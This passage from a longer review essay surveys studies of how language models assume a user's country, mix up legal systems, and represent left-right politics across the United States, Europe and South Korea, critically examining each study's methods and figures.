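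Some of the Chinese default may come from the wording of the prompts. In English, the prompt "Administrative appeal and reconsideration procedures" could refer to several countries, since both the American Social Security system and the British benefits system have a stage called reconsideration. The Chinese version uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure that mainland China regulates in its Administrative Reconsideration Law. Taiwan calls its counterpart *suyuan*, so the term is a strong clue to mainland China, in addition to the language. The Chinese prompts also use simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Other prompts, such as the one on setting a minimum wage, contain no clue apart from the script. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that wording may contribute and don't claim to isolate the effect of language. Repeating the test in traditional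 characters, with local terms removed, would show how much of the default remains.

The audit did not test any remedy. The instruction to be helpful changed little, with 25% of English answers still assuming the United States and 45% of Chinese answers assuming China. Wang and Suresh used the single-answer instruction only to reveal defaults. They recommend that models ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers, but they leave testing both to later work. Their labels also have no category for answers that ask where the user lives, so the results don't show how often models already do this.

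### American defaults in everyday questions

Few people type phrases like "Public procurement oversight mechanisms". To study more realistic requests, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, took 3,077 English queries from real conversations with chatbots, on subjects such as health, money, law and politics. One of their tests checks whether an answer avoids an American default. It has three steps:

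1. Look for a clue to the country in the query, such as the name of a US state, an American tax form or Britain's NHS.
2. If there is none, look in the answer for American agencies, dollar amounts, licences or legal concepts.
3. Fail the answer if it presents these as if they applied everywhere. Pass it if it says clearly that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

One user asked, "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer recommended the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal jobs website, although nothing in the question pointed to the United States.

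The language model GPT-5.4-mini applied the test to answers from three chatbots. Ceron and colleagues distinguish factual queries, which a single source can settle, from analytical queries, which call for advice or judgement.

| Answers that fail, % | Factual, no web search | Factual, web search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
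| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |

On this test, web search helped only Gemini, and Claude's failure rate roughly doubled, although Ceron and colleagues had expected search to improve answers. They don't explain the result. One possible reason is that an English search without a place name mostly returns American pages, which the model then summarises.

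These rates are lower than the 24% of English answers that assumed the United States in the audit, but every prompt in the audit depends on the country, whereas many of the everyday queries don't. "Foods high in protein" has much the same answer everywhere, so a model will rarely fail it. The failure rate among queries where the country matters must therefore be higher than the rates in the table. Some of the users were certainly American, though, and an answer that assumed the United States counts as a failure even if it suited them. The test also covers only American defaults, so an answer that assumed British law without saying so would pass.

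The test is also hard to apply consistently, so the percentages are best treated as rough. When two researchers scored a sample by hand, their agreement on this criterion (kappa) was 0.28, and it rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. One sample answer suggests Craigslist and DoorDash to a user who wanted the easiest way to make money. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that treats the United States as the default or just gives a few examples.

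### Is language a fair guess?

Assuming a country from the user's language is reasonable for Japanese, because most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, and asking all of them for their country would waste their time. It is hard to justify for Spanish, because even the best single guess, Mexico, would be right for only about a quarter of native speakers. The great majority of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not offered their chatbots there, so people who write to those chatbots in Chinese are more likely to live elsewhere than you would expect from the number of speakers.

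If models were simply guessing from language, they would pick a country where people speak it. To test this, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age and the emergency phone number. They had them translated into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language. They then put the questions to 32 models and measured American bias as

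B = P(observed) − P(expected)

The first term is the share of questions for which a model's response includes the American answer. The second accounts for overlap by measuring how often the American answer is also correct for a locale that uses the language. For example, a model that answers 21 when asked in Indonesian for the drinking age may be defaulting to the American answer, but 21 is also correct for Indonesia.

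Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, so B averaged 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. For most models, then, language alone doesn't determine which country's institutions the model assumes. But in 17.5% of all responses, the largest group of biased ones, the model gave the right local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. It replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5%. The defence is therefore stronger than the average score suggests, because a user who reads both answers can usually pick the right one.

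Among countries that share a language, models favoured large or rich ones. In Spanish, Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than they should have, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In French, France appeared too often and Haiti, Congo and Mali too rarely. Guessing the most populous country keeps total errors down, but the errors fall repeatedly on people from smaller countries. A Honduran who never names the country, for example, will nearly always get another country's rules when they differ from Honduras's.

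Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. The tuned models treated countries that speak the same language more evenly but were more biased towards the United States. So at least part of the American default must come from this training, as well as from the web pages the models first learned from.

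A model could better guess a user's country by considering word choice as well as language. A Portuguese speaker who writes *autocarro* for "bus" is probably from Portugal, and one who writes *ônibus* is probably from Brazil. According to *P3B3* (2026), a test of the two varieties, models often reply in Brazilian Portuguese even when the context points to Portugal. This finding is about vocabulary, but models may well miss the same clues when choosing which country's legal system to assume.

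The guess is least reliable for people who write in a language from another country, such as migrants and foreign students who use their first language, or people who write in English because they expect better answers. Wang and Suresh point out that the user usually has to notice the mismatch, and that newcomers who know little about local institutions are least able to do so. The nurse, for example, might not know that American and Chinese deadlines differ.

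### Matching rules by the problem they solve

Even when the country is clear, a model still has to find the right rule, which may have an unfamiliar name. Comparative lawyers commonly handle this problem through *functionalism*, which means starting from a practical problem and asking how each legal system solves it, whatever the solution is called. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal reasoning, uses this approach to align 55 legal issues across China, California and Germany.

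In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In Germany, it may need a parent's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. In California, it may stand unless the minor cancels it. Californian lawyers call that cancellation "disaffirmance", while German lawyers call an unapproved contract *schwebend unwirksam*, roughly "pending and ineffective". These terms aren't translations of each other, but both doctrines determine whether a seller can hold a teenager to a purchase. If nobody acts, the contract is generally binding in California but not in Germany.

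This is a concept mapping that specifies how the rules correspond and where they differ. It works because all three systems deal with recognisably the same problem. *Shura* would be harder to map this way because its purpose is disputed.

Yang and colleagues wrote 6,149 questions of three types. In the first, the model chooses the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction. In the second, it chooses the option that lists the right conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the third, it assigns each jurisdiction a conclusion from a pool.

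| Correct answers, % | One jurisdiction | Choosing the joint option | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

On the matching task, Claude got at least one jurisdiction wrong in 13% of cases and Llama in 72%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models often learn the legal conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal system. Llama's errors fit this explanation, because it was right about California in 78% of cases, Germany in 66% and China in 42%, so it often got some of the three right and mixed up the others.

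Confusion between countries is a less convincing explanation for the low scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini. GPT-5.6 was right about each single jurisdiction in only 47% to 51% of cases, hardly more often than it was right about all three. When it failed, it must usually have got all three wrong, whereas a model that swapped China and Germany would still have placed California correctly. Yang and colleagues also kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on the answer, and legal reviewers then checked it. This filter removed questions that models find hard, which helps to explain the near-perfect scores in the first two columns. But the immediate predecessors of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had therefore agreed on answers to the matching questions. A problem with the answer format seems at least as likely as a sudden loss of legal knowledge.

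Every model had trouble with citations. When Yang and colleagues weighted each correct answer by the accuracy of its legal sources, Claude had the best average score, at 52%. Retrieving legal texts for the models raised scores only a little, because the models also had to match each text to the right jurisdiction.

### When the language stays the same

The laws of China, California and Germany are written in three languages, so a model's weakness in one place could reflect its grasp of the language. Among the smaller models, Qwen3 14B scored 95% on single questions about China and 61% on Germany. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) removed the language difference by comparing three English-speaking cities, Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

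Researchers took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from Reddit's legal advice forum and removed clues to their location. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had occurred in one of three cities, including Los Angeles and Sydney. The models had to answer, cite the exact provision and summarise it, and two lawyers compared the summary with the law. In one problem, a landlord had kept a tenant's deposit for 45 days. For Los Angeles, a model gave the correct limit of 21 days but cited the wrong subsection, which counted as a minor error. When asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before trial, a model cited a section about revoked parole, which counted as a major error.

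| Responses with errors, % | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45 | 55 | 61 |
| Major error | 24 | 37 | 46 |

So even when the prompt named the place and the language stayed the same, the quality of the answer depended on where the user lived. Curran and colleagues suspect that models were trained on less text about smaller jurisdictions. Their Sydney results support this. Errors appeared in 39% of responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state of about 8 million people.

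Part of the gap may come from the problems, which were taken from a mostly American forum and may fit American law better. The models also date from late 2024 and worked without web search. Current models probably make far fewer errors, but the newer results don't show that the gap between places has closed.

### What models change when they adapt a text

Translation offers another test of whether a model uses the country it has been given. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 English maths problems into seven languages for pupils in India, Pakistan or Italy. The prompt named the country and told the model to adapt the problem to its culture. Suchdev and Lovato then labelled what happened to 6,489 names, objects, places and other entities:

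- *preserved*, if the entity stayed the same;
- *localized*, if a local equivalent replaced it;
- *generalized*, if the translation was vaguer;
- *type changed*, if a different kind of thing replaced it;
- *missing*, if the translation left it out.

Models localized 96% of personal names and 94% of currency names, but left 99% of roles such as "student" unchanged. They also kept the phrase "third-graders", although Pakistani pupils are in "Class 3" and Indian pupils are in "Standard 3". Suchdev and Lovato take this as a sign that models adapt surface details to a culture but not institutions.

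The study covered too few institutions to show this. Only 63 of the 6,489 entities, about 1%, were governing bodies or organizations, and the study had no category for legal institutions. All 21 cases of governing bodies came from a single maths problem. Models localized 13 of them and preserved none. Of the 42 organizations, they preserved 12 and localized 8, and the remaining 22 received other labels.

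Suchdev and Lovato also report that models confused India with Bangladesh. In 77 of 101 currency cases, Bengali translations for Indian pupils used the *taka*, which the researchers treat as Bangladeshi money. But *taka* is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee and appears on Indian banknotes, so these translations were probably correct for a child in Kolkata unless they used Bangladesh's currency sign. The researchers may have assumed that the word names only one currency. Neither annotator knew Bengali, although they consulted colleagues about doubtful cases. A better example, though only a single case, is a translation that replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", Bangladesh's national anthem.

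### Guessing, asking or stating the assumption

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) compares possible replies to a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. One gives a single deadline as if it applied everywhere. Another declines to discuss housing law, which avoids a false deadline but leaves the tenant without help. The paper recommends that the chatbot say that deadlines vary, offer to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, and ask for the tenant's location and the date of notice before giving a deadline.

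Models seldom ask for clarification unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when simply given a question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest this is because training rewards direct answers. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they may be worse at spotting real ambiguity than the 60% to 80% figure implies, and a chatbot that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would annoy its users.

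A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the model guesses the right country, L the minutes a user loses by relying on the wrong country's rules, and c the minutes it takes to answer a clarifying question. If the model states its assumption, the user spends s minutes reading it and notices a wrong one with probability d. The expected costs are

- guessing: (1 − p)L
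- asking: c
- stating the assumption: s + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

With the invented values p = 0.9, c = 1, s = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the costs in minutes are as follows.

| | Missed tax deadline (L = 600) | Idle curiosity (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 60 | 0.2 |
| Asking | 1 | 1 |
| Stating the assumption | 6.1 | 0.12 |

On these numbers, asking is best when a mistake would waste more than 90 minutes, and stating the assumption is best below that. Silent guessing is best only when a mistake would waste almost no time. The result depends heavily on d, the share of users who notice a wrong assumption. If only half notice, asking is best from 18 minutes upward. Nobody seems to have measured d for chatbots, and it is probably lower for people who skim long answers. This supports Wang and Suresh's advice that a model should state its assumption at the beginning.

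An app could also supply the user's location automatically. *MAPLE* (2026) tests whether models can use such information by including a location in the context of questions like "Which agency releases census numbers?" and checking whether the answer changes when the location does. With the location supplied, the chatbot wouldn't have to ask most users which country they mean, though they would give up some privacy. But people sometimes ask about a place other than the one they are in. An Italian in Berlin who wants to know how to vote may mean an election in either country, so the chatbot would still have to ask.

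## Left and right in the United States, Europe and South Korea

A chatbot can correctly identify the country a user means and still describe its politics on another country's scale. The most common scale is left-right, which sums up a person's views on many issues as a single position. This works when views on different issues tend to go together. Americans who want higher taxes on the rich usually also want looser abortion laws and stricter gun control, so a person's position on the scale predicts all three views fairly well. In a country where views combine differently, the same position predicts different views.

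### What the scale summarises

"Liberal" is the best-known example of a political label whose meaning differs between countries. It usually means progressive in the United States and pro-market in France, and the Netherlands has parties of both kinds. The VVD and D66 both call themselves liberal and sit in the same group in the European Parliament, but the VVD is on the economic right and D66 is in the progressive centre.

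Some disputes also don't fit the left-right scale. Members of the European Parliament divide mainly into left and right, but they also disagree about how much power the European Union should have. Nationalists on the far right and some parties on the far left both oppose further integration, so a member's left-right position is a poor predictor of their view on integration.

In South Korea, policy towards North Korea is part of what left and right mean. Progressives usually favour dialogue and economic cooperation with the North, and conservatives favour deterrence and a close alliance with the United States. Politicians who are on the left or right in this sense don't always hold the matching economic views. The progressive president Roh Moo-hyun pursued engagement with the North and also negotiated a free-trade agreement with the United States. The conservative Park Geun-hye campaigned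 in 2012 on a bigger welfare state, and as president closed the industrial park that the two Koreas ran together.

Political scientists usually estimate legislators' positions from their votes. DW-NOMINATE, the standard method for the US Congress, places members closer together the more often they vote the same way. It uses only the pattern of votes, not their content, and researchers interpret the main dimension as running from liberal (−1) to conservative (1). In the European Parliament, the same method also finds a main dimension, which researchers call left-right. But a score of −0.5 in one chamber may not represent the same position as −0.5 in the other, because the members voted on different things.

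### Finding the American scale inside a model

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for the American scale inside three small open models. Language models process text in layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*, components that gather information from earlier words and output a list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict a property from such numbers. For a head with output x, the prediction is

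ŷ = θ · x

where θ is a list of weights, one for each number in x. If yᵢ is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker i, training chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ|θ|²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training cases. This matters here because a head in Llama 2, one of the three models, outputs 128 numbers, and each probe learned from only 276 lawmakers.

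The researchers asked each model for a statement by a named US politician and supplied the opening words, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head before the model continued the sentence. The sample was 552 politicians, made up of the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress. The researchers trained each probe on half of them and tested it on the other half. In each model, the probe on the best head ordered the unseen politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. More flexible probes were hardly more accurate.

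Two further tests suggest that the probes had found more than a list of politicians. Kim, Evans and Schein applied them, without retraining, to prompts about 400 American news outlets, and the predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. They also changed the heads' outputs while the models wrote short essays, replacing x with

x + ασθ

where σ is the usual spread of the head's output and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Positive values of α made the essays more conservative and negative ones more liberal. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

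A correlation of 0.85 still sounds more impressive than it is, because American parties are so far apart. In this Congress the two parties were nearly equal in size and hardly overlapped on DW-NOMINATE. If a probe always gets the party right, its rank correlation is roughly

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25w

where w is its rank correlation within each party. A probe that knew only the party and ordered its members at random would therefore score 0.75. A score of 0.85 implies a w of 0.4, so the models do separate moderates from hardliners, but only moderately well. Kim, Evans and Schein themselves warn that a single line may fit less polarised countries badly.

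### From Congress to the European Parliament

In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament, from 15 countries. The prompt differed only in naming the European Parliament and the year 1999. The target was each member's left-right score, which other researchers had estimated from the member's votes using NOMINATE. For comparison, Nourji also ran the probes on members of four US Congresses, three of them from the same years as the European data.

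In a control condition, Nourji gave the models the names of US lawmakers and asked them only to reverse the letters. He then tested whether the probes could still predict the lawmakers' ideology.

| Rank correlation of the best head | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
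| US names, letters reversed | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

All three models contain some information about where European politicians stand, but much less than they do about American ones. The European probes also generalised worse. Their correlations were 0.08 to 0.17 lower for new members than for those they were trained on, compared with a drop of 0.01 to 0.02 for the 2019–2021 Congress.

The older Congresses gave nearly the same results as the recent one, so the age of the European data isn't the main reason the models did worse in Europe. Nourji suggests that the models saw less English text about European members, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that the European left-right dimension may not match the American one. The thesis can't separate these explanations. The number of parties probably contributes too. Knowing whether an American member is a Democrat or a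 Republican is enough to reach 0.75, but to do as well in Europe, a model has to know where dozens of national parties stand.

Nourji then ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted ideology, once for the 2019–2021 Congress and once for the European Parliament. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings for different Congresses correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, while rankings from the letter-reversal task correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62. When Nourji shuffled the ideology scores, the correlation stayed below 0.25. Nourji concludes that the models' representations of American and European ideology share part of their structure.

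### Why a successful probe proves less than it seems to

A probe can show that a model contains information about ideology, but not that the model uses it. When models were given the task of spelling senators' names backwards, which doesn't require knowing their politics, probes could still predict those politics with a correlation of 0.68 to 0.77. The models apparently represent this information whether or not it is relevant. For American politics, the steering experiment provides evidence that models use the information, since changing their internal numbers changed the text they produced. Nourji did no such experiment for Europe and says that one is needed.

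Even the American direction may not matter for every task. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) used the same three models as Nourji. According to Nourji's summary of the paper, the liberal-conservative direction carried over to detecting bias in text but not to simulating how people vote.

Similar head rankings don't prove that the two scales are one concept. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, and the first predicts American ideology while the second predicts European ideology. The American probe would have the weights (1, 0) and the European probe (0, 1). The head would rank at the top for both, even though the two directions are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. Real heads output over a hundred numbers, which leaves room for many unrelated directions.

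The prompts may also have made the rankings look alike. The American and European versions have almost the same wording, and Nourji recorded the numbers at the same final word, "that". The letter-reversal prompt differs in wording, task and ending. Heads that carry facts about a named person to the end of a sentence like "[name] said that" would rank high for both parliaments, whatever the fact. A fairer control would keep the sentence and predict something unpolitical, such as the legislators' ages.

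A better test of a shared concept would be to apply the American probe to European politicians without retraining it, as Kim, Evans and Schein did with news outlets. Nourji trained separate probes and doesn't report this test. The thesis also leaves out the second European dimension, support for integration, which would be especially informative because Congress has no counterpart to it. More generally, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that probes for one axis can mix up several political concepts, and they extend probing to several dimensions.

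### American and South Korean statements

Other researchers measure which political statements a model assigns higher probability, without studying its internals. In *Polar*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,004 pairs of opposing American statements and 1,009 pairs of South Korean ones, taken mostly from party manifestos, press releases and news. They translated every pair into the other language, for a total of 4,026 pairs.

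Each item has a neutral opening and three possible continuations. One opening is about what a modern framework for labour should do. The left-wing continuation is about higher wages and collective bargaining, the right-wing one is about more flexible labour laws, and the third, about labelling storage boxes, checks that the model can recognise nonsense. The model doesn't write anything. A program calculates the probability that the model assigns to each continuation and adjusts it for length. The position score is

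position = p₂ − p₁

where p₁ is the share of items for which the left or progressive continuation is more probable than the right or conservative one, and p₂ is the share for which it is less probable. A score of −0.28 therefore means that the left won 64% of the time. Because the method needs the model's exact probabilities, it works for open models but not for most commercial chatbots.

Kim, Kim and colleagues tested 38 models, 15 of them built for Korean. On American content in English, all 38 leaned left on economic issues and progressive on social and cultural ones. On South Korean content in Korean, their scores clustered around zero on both axes, with some models on either side. The averages for the original and translated items show that this difference has two sources.

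| Average position | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American content, economic | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| South Korean content, economic | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| American content, sociocultural | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| South Korean content, sociocultural | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The main comparison is between American items in English and Korean items in Korean, so both the country and the language differ. The difference on the economic axis is 0.29, but it shrinks to 0.08 when both sets are in English. Much of the apparent difference in attitude to South Korean politics therefore comes from the Korean language. Translation may add to this effect, because GPT-5.5 translated the items and the researchers revised only the translations that failed their checks.

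The averages near zero also combine opposite leanings. On South Korean items in Korean, models leaned right on the market economy (0.18) and left on labour (−0.16). The Korean-specialised models differed from the global models by an average of 0.10 on these items, compared with 0.03 on American content. On the market economy, the global models scored 0.25 and the Korean-specialised models 0.07.

Scores averaged −0.02 for international relations and 0.00 for defence and security, the topics that include policy towards North Korea. This could mean that the models are balanced, or equally that they don't consistently distinguish left from right on these topics, since a model that chose between the continuations at random would also average zero. The check with the storage boxes can't separate these explanations, because a model can detect nonsense without representing anything about Korean politics.

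### One coding scheme for two countries

Kim, Kim and colleagues decided which statements count as left using categories from the Manifesto Project, whose coders split party manifestos into single statements and give each a code, such as 504 for expanding the welfare state. The collection covers more than 1,300 parties in 67 countries. A shared list of codes makes the countries comparable, but each code must indicate the same political direction in each country. Several of Polar's labels may not meet this requirement.

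| Manifesto code | Label in Polar | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| 406, protectionism: positive | left | The Republican platform of 2024 promised tariffs on imports |
| 301, decentralisation | progressive | American conservatives often defend the rights of states |
| 201, freedom and human rights | progressive | South Korean conservatives campaign on human rights in North Korea |
| 601, national way of life: positive | conservative | South Korean progressives also appeal to the nation, for example against Japan |
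| 101 and 102, special relationships with other countries | either | Warmth towards Washington is more typical of the Korean right, and warmth towards Pyongyang of the left |

These errors are possible but not proven. The researchers paired the statements by hand, and reviewers who knew each country checked them, so someone may have noticed such cases. Polar's list of American topics doesn't mention states' rights but does include tariffs. The scheme gives no direction for codes 101 and 102, so somebody had to decide which statement was progressive.

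The scheme comes from a long tradition of comparing party systems, and it can misfit any country. The first two problems concern the United States, which supplies most of the training text, so it would be wrong to call the scheme simply American. Even the Manifesto Project's own left-right index disagrees with Polar in places, because the index counts "freedom and human rights" towards the right.

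Polar's sociocultural score also assumes that law and order, equality, international relations and defence should count equally. If North Korea divides South Korean parties more than gender quotas do, an average over these categories understates that division. Sartori's warning about differences of degree applies here, because a model's −0.05 and another country's −0.15 are comparable only if both axes run between the same poles.

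A developer could instead let each country's parties define the scale. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked language models to vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. For each country, they trained a statistical model to predict experts' ratings of the parties from how the parties voted, then used it to place the language models on that scale. A motion therefore counts as left-wing only if the left in that country tended to vote for it. The language models scored around the centre-left in all three countries.

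Using local votes doesn't remove every shared assumption, because the experts rated all parties on the same economic left-right axis and the same cultural axis, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The models' positions are also hard to interpret. In the Netherlands, they scored about 5 to 6 on the cultural axis, while progressive parties with similar economic positions scored 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a real cultural difference, but a model that often voted at random would also score near the middle, and many of the models they tested were small and old.

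### The same questionnaire in several languages

Most studies of models' politics use the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10. Its makers assigned fixed points to each answer, so agreeing with a given statement changes the score by the same amount in every country.

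*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages. The test varied the instructions, the order of the options and other details over 300 combinations, because models' answers depend heavily on these details. Changing the language often moved the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian and Persian moved them about as much as French and German, so the size of the shift didn't depend in any simple way on how much training text a language has.

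Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as personas such as a libertarian leftist or an authoritarian rightist. The language rarely changed the order of these personas. A model playing a libertarian leftist stayed closer to the libertarian-left corner than to the authoritarian-right one in every language. They conclude that the models probably apply one political map across languages, which translation shifts slightly.

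This is weaker evidence for a shared map than it appears. The questionnaire uses the same statements and scoring in every language, so it can't detect a local dimension such as attitudes toward North Korea or European integration. Some persona instructions also described the political principles in detail, and a model can follow such a description without having learned what "left" means in Slovenia.

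When told to be authoritarian leftists, the models moved to the left on 74% of the economic statements but gave authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones, slightly below chance. (These averages exclude the smallest model, whose answers were close to random.) The models seem to associate left-wing economics with socially libertarian views. These views usually go together in American politics, but in much of post-communist Europe, voters who want a bigger welfare state are often socially conservative. Debevc and colleagues don't establish the cause of the result, which could also be safety training that discourages authoritarian statements.

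A shift of half a point matters more when the aim is to compare models. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, tested five models with the official English and Spanish versions of the questionnaire, both without a persona and in the roles of five Argentine political camps. On average, all the models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side in both languages. Their positions within that region shifted between languages, but not in a common direction.

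| Spanish score minus English score | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.32 | −0.58 |
| Qwen | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 0.13 | −0.07 |

GPT-3.5 moved to the right in Spanish by 88% of the average distance between the three OpenAI models in English. It was further left than GPT-4o in English but further right in Spanish. The order of the personas stays stable because a capable model's personas are far apart, so a small shift doesn't change their order. Competing models are often only about a point apart, so a small shift can reverse theirs.

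In October, the same economists examined the cause in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), adding French and running the main test without personas. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models changed order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals came from Mistral Large moving from furthest right to furthest left. New machine translations of the questionnaire gave broadly the same pattern, so errors in the official versions can't explain it.

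The wording of the statements also mattered. In this test, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the right in Spanish, but the shift disappeared when the economists reworded the English and Spanish statements by translating them into German and back. With a different political test, there were still differences between languages, but not in the same models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting-advice websites and found hardly any differences across five Western European languages. The size of the effect evidently depends on the questionnaire, so a half-point shift is not good evidence that a model has a "Spanish ideology".

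### One shared map or an American one

Two accounts fit most of these results. Models may have a general representation of left and right that works in many countries, with an offset for each language or political system. Or they may have learned the American version from mostly English text and apply it everywhere. Under both accounts, European ideology would be decodable and large differences between personas would survive translation, because left and right overlap across countries. For example, a party that wants higher taxes and stronger unions is on the left in the United States, Europe and South Korea.

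The accounts make different predictions where the countries disagree, as two invented South Korean politicians illustrate. Minjun supports free trade and engagement with North Korea, and Seoyeon supports a larger welfare state and a hard line toward the North. The American-style score uses only economics, while the Korean-style score weights economics at 0.3 and policy toward North Korea at 0.7. Negative scores stand for the left.

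| | Economics | North Korea | American-style score | Korean-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minjun | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Seoyeon | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.47 |

The American-style score puts Minjun to the right of Seoyeon, and the Korean-style score puts him to the left. Adding an offset can't correct the order, because it moves both politicians by the same amount. A model with a Korean-style map, with or without an offset, should order them correctly, and a model that uses the American one should reverse them.

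So far the evidence suggests something in between. The models probably learned something about European politics beyond what they learned about Congress, since Llama 3.1 reached 0.67 in Nourji's results on members who seldom appear in American news. A single offset per language also looks too simple, because in the October study Qwen's scores without a persona barely changed between English and Spanish, but they did when it played two of the Argentine camps. The trouble with the authoritarian left is what we would expect if the models had borrowed a bundle of views. None of these studies tested politicians or statements on which two national scales disagree.

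Researchers could train a probe on members of Congress and apply it to South Korean legislators who are left-wing on the economy but hawkish on North Korea, or the reverse, then compare the probe's ranking with one by Korean experts. The model would need enough information about these legislators, or gaps in its knowledge would look like an American bias. Researchers could also use the probe's direction to steer the model to the right while it writes in Korean about inter-Korean relations. If the text becomes more hawkish, the model has linked North Korea to its general representation of the right. If only its remarks on taxes and welfare change, it probably hasn't made that link.

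It would also help to separate the effect of language from that of country. Polar's translated items do this in part. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asks models identical questions about one country's parties in its four national languages, so that only the language changes. The reverse comparison, with one language and several countries, is just as easy to set up. Researchers could ask a model in Spanish to place parties from Spain, Mexico and Argentina on a left-right scale. Local experts could then check whether Argentines would recognise its placement of Peronism, which has had both left-wing and right-wing governments.

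## Language models as raters of democracy

Countries are hard to compare when each country's parties define the scale. The alternative is to write one scale for every country and publish the wording. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, does this for democracy. Its 2026 dataset has 531 indicators and covers 182 countries, mostly from 1900 onward. Because the wording is public, researchers can put the same question to a language model and to a panel of experts, and compare the answers.

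### What V-Dem counts as democracy

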